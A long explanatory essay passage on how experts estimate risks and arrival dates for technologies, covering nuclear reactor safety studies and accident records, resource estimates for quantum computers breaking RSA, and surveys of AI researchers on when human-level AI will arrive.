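In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do better. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works back through the ways its pumps, valves, power supply or operators could have caused the failure. The probabilities come from records of the same kinds of part in other uses.

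Suppose, with invented figures, that emergency cooling can fail when needed because the power is out (a chance of 2 in 1,000), a valve sticks (2 in 1,000) or an operator turns it off by mistake (6 in 1,000). The total chance of failure is then roughly 1 in 100. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, a large break followed by failed cooling happens once in a million years. If a small leak happens once in 500 years, a small leak followed by failed cooling happens once in 50,000 years. In this example, small leaks cause about twenty times as many meltdowns as large breaks, and an operator's mistake is the most likely reason for the cooling to fail.

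Rasmussen's group found something similar. In May 1973, before doing much of this work, he had told the commission that a core melt with serious health effects had a chance of about one in a million a year, the figure that regulators had long had in mind. His draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000. Small leaks, human error and causes that disabled several systems at once contributed most of the risk. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version, also known by its number, WASH-1400, gave one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and allowed for an error of a factor of 5 either way. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission that year.)

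In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's method had identified this type of accident, but it could not be used to predict which plant would have one or when.

The summary of the Reactor Safety Study compared reactors with familiar dangers, and concluded that 100 of them were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, admitted that peer review had been inadequate, and accepted its reviewers' warning about the study's absolute risk figures. According to the NRC's own history, the summary presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty.

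### The accident record

*Nuclear Power in the World Today*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts civil operating experience at around 20,000 reactor-years. Three large core-melt accidents have occurred at power plants in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. The table compares this record with the study's estimate, taking US experience as about 4,500 reactor-years. The last column gives the chance of at least as many melts as actually occurred if the study's estimate of one in 20,000 were right.

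| Record | Core melts | Expected | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, counting each accident once | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| World, counting each melted reactor | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| United States only | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |

The 0.4% figure overstates the evidence against the study, because it treats the three Fukushima melts as independent when one tsunami caused them all. It is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three in all. The estimate then looks about three times too low, which is within its stated error. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, the expected number of accidents would have been five.

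The record is much stronger evidence against the old assumption of one in a million. If that assumption were correct, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about one in 760,000.

Researchers who made such comparisons have disagreed, partly because they judged different estimates at different times. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in a nuclear engineering journal, concluded that the study's figure could not be too low, but it was published before Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events in the record up to then, when a commonly used rate of one in 10,000 would have predicted about one. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) found that the record rules out the industry's risk analyses with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions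 and over time. This is convincing for estimates near one in a million, but the simple count above is too weak to reject one in 20,000.

A worldwide count also does not apply neatly to any one design, because it gives an average across different reactors and sites. Rasmussen's group studied only the American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. In the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, the reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled away, whereas in the American reactors it slows down. Fukushima's reactors were similar in design to American ones, but a plant in Illinois does not face a tsunami like the one that hit them.

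The fleet also changes. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, notes the argument that the industry repairs the weaknesses each accident exposes, so old accidents may overstate today's risk. It also reports that some experts think nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant, because every plant is different. Rasmussen's group made a related point in 1975, when they warned readers not to multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because those would be different reactors, which makes the figure hard to refute as well as to extend.

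### Designs with no operating record

Manufacturers claim far lower risks for new designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for the French company Areva's EPR and about one in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. The physicist M. V. Ramana, whom the page cites, calls such figures misleading. Operating experience cannot settle the matter, because by the same calculation used for aircraft parts, 100 EPRs would have to run for about 48,000 years without a core-damage accident before anyone could be 95% confident that the risk is as low as Areva claims.

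American regulators faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when manufacturers proposed reactors much larger than any then running. Until then, regulators had relied on the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if everything else failed. In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of such a large reactor might break through the containment. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that designers could assume it would work, and an industry group said that a meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Clifford Beck, a technical adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that General Electric had missed the value of independent defences of different kinds.

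The commission compromised. Its 1965 draft rules required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The accident at Three Mile Island later supported Beck's side. The emergency cooling worked, but operators turned it down, and the containment then held in most of the radioactivity.

The NRC says its present approach combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. For a new design, analysts can often take the failure rates of pumps and valves from older plants. They have to rely more on judgement in choosing which accidents to include in the event trees, because no reactor of that kind has yet had an accident.

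## What is known about large quantum computers before one exists

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Governments are already replacing that encryption, because mathematicians have proved that a large enough machine could break it. Experts can also estimate how large the machine would have to be, but they have much weaker grounds for predicting when anyone will build it, and a few doubt that anyone can.

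### What Shor proved

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. Quantum mechanics describes a group of n qubits with 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible string of 0s and 1s. Measuring the qubits gives only one string, and the chance of getting it is the square of the size of its amplitude.

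If a quantum computer only tried every answer at once, a measurement would return one at random. But amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so a program can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. Programmers know how to do this only for some problems.

One known use of a large quantum computer would be factoring large numbers. An RSA key, a common form of encryption key, contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with the key. In a 2,048-bit key, the product has 617 digits, which makes it far too large to factor with any known method on an ordinary computer.

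In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to turn factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which run 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can work on all the powers together and use cancellation to reveal the pattern's length.

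Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor a number in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in its number of digits. In later versions of the method, doubling the number of digits makes the computation take about eight times as long. Most experts believe that ordinary computers can't factor quickly, but Shor did not prove this. He wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that nobody knew how to build the machine, and that scaling up a small one might "present fundamental difficulties".

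### What fault tolerance adds

The main difficulty is noise. Good qubits today make an error about once in 1,000 operations. At that rate, a program of 10,000 operations would finish without an error less than once in 20,000 attempts, and breaking an RSA key takes billions of operations.

In the late 1990s several groups proved the threshold theorem, which Kalai (2026) summarises in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*. According to the theorem, long quantum computations are possible if the error rate is below a certain constant and the errors are sufficiently local and only weakly correlated. Engineers can then run longer computations by using more qubits, without having to keep improving them.

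Quantum error correction stores one reliable "logical" qubit in a patch of many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, each patch has a distance d, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt it undetected, and uses about 2(d + 1)² physical qubits. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, each increase of d by 2 divides the patch's failure rate by a constant. Above the threshold, the added qubits introduce errors faster than the checks can remove them.

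The table shows how many physical qubits one logical qubit needs in order to fail no more than once in 10¹⁵ rounds of error checking. It uses a common approximation, in which the threshold is 1% and the failure rate per round is 0.1 × (p ÷ 1%)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and d is the code distance.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,600 |
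| 0.2% | 3,200 |
| 0.5% | 17,300 |
| 0.8% | 167,000 |
| 1% or more | no number is enough |

The threshold theorem, like the theorems about idealised AI agents such as AIXI, holds only for machines that meet its assumptions, but physicists can test those assumptions on small devices.

### The shrinking machine

Shor's proof and the threshold theorem don't give a size for the machine. To estimate one, researchers design the whole computation on paper and count the qubits it needs. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, collected earlier estimates and added their own. They called their figures ballpark numbers, "not exacting predictions of the future".

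| Year | Physical qubits for a 2,048-bit key | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6.5 billion | 410 days | Flat grid, 0.2% errors |
| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Each qubit linked to ten others |
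| 2026 | 26,000 | About seven months | Movable atoms |
| 2026 | 23,000 | About three days | "Cat" qubits that never suffer one type of error |

The 2025 figure comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025), which reduces the number of qubits partly by running the computation for longer. The machine it describes would need about 22 times fewer qubits than the 2019 one but run for about 16 times as long, so the total work, measured in qubits multiplied by days, fell by only about a quarter.

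His count rests partly on unproved assumptions. The computation needs 1,280 logical qubits that mostly sit idle, which he stores densely at 430 physical qubits each. Another 131 are in active use at 1,352 each, and a work area takes about 170,000 more. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million in case the storage works slightly less well than he expects. He also relies on an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, but he tested it on a real 2,048-bit number and found a suitable set of 25,000 primes in ten seconds. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a proof of the logical part of such attacks for a machine without noise, written so that a computer program can check each step.

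Gidney assumes a square grid of qubits that each fail once in 1,000 operations, a round of error checks every microsecond, and control electronics that react in ten microseconds. His margin of about 100,000 qubits would not cover a serious error in these assumptions. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual error rate with rates measured on superconducting machines. The median requirement is then about 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the top of the 90% range is about forty times the bottom.

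Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. The much lower figures of 2026 don't contradict him, because all of them change those assumptions:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, use more efficient error-correcting codes. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that these need each qubit to connect to ten others, some of them far away, and that the codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred.
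- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) relies on atoms that lasers can move around. The running time of seven months comes from Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*.
- *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses qubits made of light in a superconducting circuit. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the calculation assumes that a qubit goes 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, while the company behind it has achieved 44 minutes. At about an hour, the machine would need 45,000 qubits.

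As in exploratory engineering, these estimates show only that a machine of a certain size would be enough to break RSA. People who rely on RSA need to know a size below which no machine could break it, and nobody has a useful proof of one.

### Replacing the encryption first

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three post-quantum standards. These are encryption and signature methods for ordinary computers, based on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer. NIST's draft timetable would discourage the use of systems vulnerable to quantum attack after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* reports that regulators are pressing financial firms to replace RSA-2048 by 2035.

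Gidney supports these dates, although he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs 7 years to replace its encryption. If a quantum computer that can break the current encryption appears within 27 years, some of the copied records will become readable while they are still sensitive. The hospital can therefore have good reason to start replacing its encryption now, without knowing when such a computer will arrive.

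The evidence that the replacement methods are secure is weaker than the evidence for Shor's result, because failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

Some researchers now treat the details of quantum attacks as dangerous. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes. They withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing the evidence. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size for the attack's most computationally demanding step and that it passed 9,000 random tests, but it cannot show that anyone can build the hardware.

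### Kalai's objection

Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, believes that large quantum computers are impossible. He accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that real noise meets its conditions. Error correction works because many qubits in a patch rarely fail together. In 2006 he conjectured that whenever two physical qubits are entangled (linked so that neither has a complete description of its own), noise has a substantial chance of scrambling both at once.

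Suppose two qubits never interact directly, but become entangled through a third that interacts with each in turn. Each interaction has a 0.5% chance of scrambling its pair. In the standard model, the original two qubits are both directly scrambled only if both interactions scramble their pairs, which has a 1 in 40,000 chance. If Kalai is right, the chance is closer to 1 in 200.

In a simplified model, Kalai proves that if correlations of this kind hold between every pair of qubits at a rate t, at least a quarter of the qubits fail together with a probability of about 2t/9 or more. If t is 0.5%, that happens at least about once in 900 rounds, however many qubits the machine has. Gidney's design has to survive more than 40 billion rounds in a single run.

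Kalai does not give a physical cause for such noise. He worked backwards from the kind of noise that would defeat error correction, and writes that he did not see the conjecture itself as a reason for people to change their minds. The physicist John Preskill showed in 2012 that fault tolerance survives correlated noise if the correlations weaken quickly enough with distance and with the number of qubits involved. Kalai answers that he doubts they weaken this quickly. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011) classes his objections as speculative but calls his work valuable for understanding noise.

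He puts more weight on a separate argument, which he developed with Guy Kindler. They showed, under standard assumptions about noise, that without error correction, noise makes a quantum device's output easy for an ordinary computer to imitate. He infers that such devices may never become good enough for error correction to work.

### What the experiments show

In 2024 Google's researchers stored a logical qubit on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, using patches of distance 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2.1, and the largest patch failed about once in 700 rounds of error correction. The threshold theorem predicts this improvement when physical error rates are below the threshold. The result is direct evidence against the view that noise would always overwhelm error correction.

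But the factor of 2.1 is much smaller than the roughly 10 expected if error rates were a tenth of the threshold. If the factor stayed at 2.1, reaching Gidney's target would take a patch of distance 81, or about 13,400 physical qubits for each active logical qubit, ten times as many as he assumes.

The experiment also can't rule out Kalai's conjecture. If a quarter of the qubits failed together once in 900 rounds, they would leave the stored value wrong about half the time, so every patch would fail at least about 0.05% of the time. Willow's largest patch failed 0.14% of the time. If two more enlargements reduced failures at the same rate, the figure would fall to 0.03%, below that limit, which would count against this version of the conjecture. If the correlated noise were weaker than 0.5%, a decisive test would need even larger patches. Kalai also proposes tests with only three or four qubits,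 but researchers would have to infer the pattern of the noise indirectly. A critic told him that few would bother because they think the conjecture is so unlikely, and he called this a fair assessment.

Google's group did find bursts of correlated errors, which hit many qubits together about once an hour in a simpler code that guards against only one type of error. The group did not know the cause. The bursts were far rarer than Kalai's conjecture would suggest for highly entangled qubits, and this code involves little entanglement, so they don't confirm the conjecture. They are still a serious engineering problem, because each run of Gidney's computation takes 12 hours.

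Other groups have made more logical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, lists 48 on a machine built by Quantinuum and up to 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and QuEra. Gidney's computation needs about 1,400, with far lower error rates than anyone has shown at that scale.

### Dates, costs and uses

Neither Shor's theorem nor the threshold theorem gives a date for a large quantum computer. Gidney's design needs roughly 800 times as many physical qubits as the largest machines in *Quantum Horizon*, which have about 1,200. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, reports that IBM aims for 100,000 qubits by 2033 and Quantinuum for a fully fault-tolerant machine by 2029. These are business plans, and the theorems cannot show whether the companies will meet them. Better algorithms could bring the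 date forward as much as better hardware, but their timing is hard to predict. An executive at a security company told Computer Weekly that advances "will come in large steps that are unpredictable".

The theorems also don't establish what a large quantum computer would cost. Turning an estimate of a million qubits into a budget requires knowing what each qubit will cost to make, cool and control, and nobody has made qubits in such numbers.

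We also cannot deduce from Shor's result which other uses will matter. One candidate is chemistry. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) compares the RSA attack with a calculation for FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The FeMoco calculation needs about 1,460 logical qubits, almost the same number as the attack, and less than a sixth as many of the most demanding operations. A machine that could break RSA could therefore probably run this calculation too. Whether the result would help anyone make cheaper fertiliser depends on chemistry that the qubit count does not cover.

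Even the experts who started the field did not foresee its best-known use. In 1982 Richard Feynman suggested that computers built on quantum principles might simulate quantum physics more efficiently than ordinary ones. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered that quantum computers could break codes.

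## Forecasts of arrival dates, costs and social effects

Physicists and engineers have a much poorer record of predicting when a technology will arrive, what it will cost and how people will use it. Writers on forecasting often illustrate this with remarks by Ernest Rutherford, Wilbur Wright and Lewis Strauss, who were each unusually well placed to judge but went wrong for different reasons.

### Three famous misjudgements

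In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago.

Rutherford was talking about experiments in which physicists at his laboratory fired protons at lithium. Only about one proton in a hundred million struck a nucleus, but each one that did released more than thirty times its own energy. The experimenters therefore put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out. The remark was right about that method and still is. His mistake was to extend it to every other method. No physical law ruled those out, so the discovery of a new process could prove him wrong.

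The physicist Leo Szilard read Rutherford's remark in a newspaper and was annoyed enough to try to prove it wrong. He soon thought of a neutron chain reaction, but did not know which element would sustain one until chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938. Rutherford may have been less sure than he sounded. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject in case it became important for defence.

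In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. Nobody seems to have written the remark down when he made it, and other versions have him putting flight beyond their lifetimes or a thousand years off. Hardly anyone alive knew more about flying, but the remark was probably an expression of gloom more than an estimate, since he made it after the disappointing glider trials of summer 1901.

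Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in September 1954 that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also looked forward to the end of famine and to longer lives. His son later said that he had been thinking of fusion, on which American physicists were then working in secret. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Other experts were much more cautious. In 1951 Guy Suits, General Electric's research director, had described atomic power as a costly and inconvenient way to get energy, and he expected it to remain so for a long time.

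### What reactors cost

Strauss's hope had some basis in physics. A reactor uses so little uranium that fuel adds less than a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, but that cost also includes building the plant.

The US Department of Energy compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 American reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977. After allowing for inflation and leaving out interest, it found that the average reactor cost about three times its owner's estimate. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the estimate, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times. Owners raised their estimates over the years, but costs rose faster. New safety rules after Three Mile Island explain part of the later increase, but they cannot explain the doubling for the earliest group, because most of those reactors were running before the accident.

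The most recent American example is a pair of AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Their owners expected to pay about $14 billion. The reactors started about seven years late and cost about $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity. A kilowatt of capacity running 90% of the time produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year. If the owners have to recover 7% of the cost each year, they need about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour before paying for fuel or staff. American households pay roughly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in total, including the cost of power lines.

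An engineer in 1954 could not have predicted from reactor physics how often a regulator would change the rules. Costs also varied between countries, and South Korea built its later reactors more cheaply than its first ones.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

People remember famous mistakes because they are funny, so a list of them cannot show how often experts are wrong. A few researchers have checked the accuracy of whole collections of past forecasts.

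In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of an American think tank, published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. It included home computers and pocket telephones, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Judges marked about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but less than about 50% of those in other fields. Some items, such as "multiple applications of lasers", were so vague that they could hardly fail, so the marks depend partly on how strict the judges were.

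*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test for dates, counting a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would have to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. The researchers also rated how much interpretation each forecast needed to be checked, and found that those in government documents needed the most. Forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the year.

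Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much more favourable results. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only those in fields they knew. A forecast counted as true if someone in any advanced country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or begun to use one. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

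The table shows how much the definition of success differs between these studies.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | The innovation had happened by 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% on average |

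Suppose that in 1996 someone predicted a weapon for 2020 and the weapon appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast the highest score. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule would accept only arrival dates from about 2013 to 2027.

Kott and Perconti's handling of vague forecasts also helped the score. They discarded statements that were too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and rewrote others. Where a forecaster had written that something might be possible if research went well, they recorded a plain prediction that it would be available. This made the forecasts easier to score but removed any indication of the forecaster's confidence, so the average of 0.76 does not measure calibration. Some forecasts also described only small advances on existing equipment. One from 1999 was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which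 marks a target for a bomb. The US Air Force fitted one to a Predator drone that same year.

Kott and Perconti admit a more serious gap in that they did not count important technologies that none of their sources had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten safe developments but misses the one that decides a war would score 100%. Their sources also disagreed. The novelist put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while an analyst predicted that no such gun would be available on any aircraft or ground vehicle, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

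None of these three studies shows how well a guesser would have done, but a smaller one, which Kott and Perconti describe, allows a rough comparison. In 1981 its participants predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but not much.

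### Why some costs are predictable

Albright suggested that forecasts about computers did well because rising capability and falling cost were already visible trends in 1967. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested trends of this kind in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using cost and production records for 62 technologies. Most of the technologies were chemicals, but the records also covered computer hardware and energy.

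They compared six formulas. The best known is Moore's law, in its general form that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another comes from Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer unrelated to the brothers, who noticed in 1936 that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. In symbols,

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (total produced)^(−b),

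where b measures how quickly producers learn. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32.

Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by hindcasting, which meant fitting it to the data up to some past year, predicting later costs and comparing the predictions with the actual costs. Scoring the forecasts needed no panel of judges, and a cost in dollars leaves little room for vagueness. Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% every year, a constant rate of decline as in Moore's law.

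These curves need years of data from a product that people already buy, so nobody could have drawn one for reactors in 1954. A technology that never found customers leaves no long record, so the sample is biased towards successes. American reactors became more expensive, instead of cheaper, as companies built more of them.

Someone who fits a curve also has to choose its shape. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. He expected use to level off at about 72% of the population. *Making AI Inevitable* puts the American figure today at about 92% and adds that Modis presented his estimate as notional.

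### Collingridge's dilemma

Forecasting the social effects of a technology is harder still, because few people want to measure them until they have happened. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this puts governments in a dilemma. They can change a new technology cheaply, but they cannot foresee why they would need to. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example, he cited a British royal commission that, when cars were new, expected their worst problem to be the dust they raised from untarred roads.

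Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923, and at a government conference in 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that it would poison the public. The warning was early and correct, but the industry's influence delayed action, and the United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. By contrast, when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, those gases were already in use worldwide, yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and manufacturers found substitutes. Cryptographers are avoiding the dilemma by replacing RSA before anyone has a machine that can break it. They can do so because they know from Shor's proof precisely which harm to expect.

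Collingridge thought governments should assume they will make mistakes, rather than try to forecast better, and prefer technologies that are cheap to correct. Such technologies come in small units, take little time to build and leave alternatives open. Large reactors do badly by that standard because an owner who decides after eight years of construction that a reactor was a mistake has already spent most of the money.

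### When researchers expect human-level AI

Nobody can draw a cost curve for a machine that doesn't exist, so people who want a date for human-level AI usually ask AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, reported in 1973. Of those polled, 17% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence in about twenty years. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who voted thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

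Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 asking when there would be an even chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked about more capable machines, ones that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to consider only whether such machines are feasible, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The fourth round took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, and its figures here are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

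| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit that pattern, since the expected wait shrank by 27 years over the eight years between its first and last rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), however, reports a 2019 survey in which researchers who had answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. The big shift to earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Even then, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier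 by only one year on average, while the date for outperforming humans at everything moved by thirteen.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave an average date 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by fixed years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. In the 2024 round, the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was still 56 years. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, which means many respondents cannot have had a settled view of the question.

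To combine the answers, analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The method of combining answers can change the forecast by decades. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose dates centuries away.

### Who answered, and what their answers are worth

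*Making AI Inevitable* objects that such surveys make speculation look scientific. Its complaint about Müller and Bostrom's sample is fair. About 68% of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited researchers in AI, and that 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who attend such a conference already think the subject is worth their time. The two groups' answers did not differ enormously, though, with a median date of 2040 for the conference-goers and 2050 for the most cited researchers.

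AI Impacts samples much more carefully. Since 2023 it has written to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, paid those who took part and not mentioned risk in the invitation. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that women and people who had studied in Asia answered less often, but that correcting for this would change little. The organisers think the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

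Better sampling gives a more accurate picture of what researchers believe without making those beliefs more likely to be right. The uncertainty band around the 2023 result was narrower than the year before, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was only because more people had answered, not because they agreed more. Newspapers rarely include such a caution. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

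AI researchers have no record of successful predictions about human-level AI, because it has not arrived, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 they gave an even chance that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. Researchers can also be wrong for the reasons that misled Rutherford and Wright, either by judging from known methods or by reacting to the latest result. Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but she defends asking for them because a government deciding whether to regulate AI already relies on some guess about its future.

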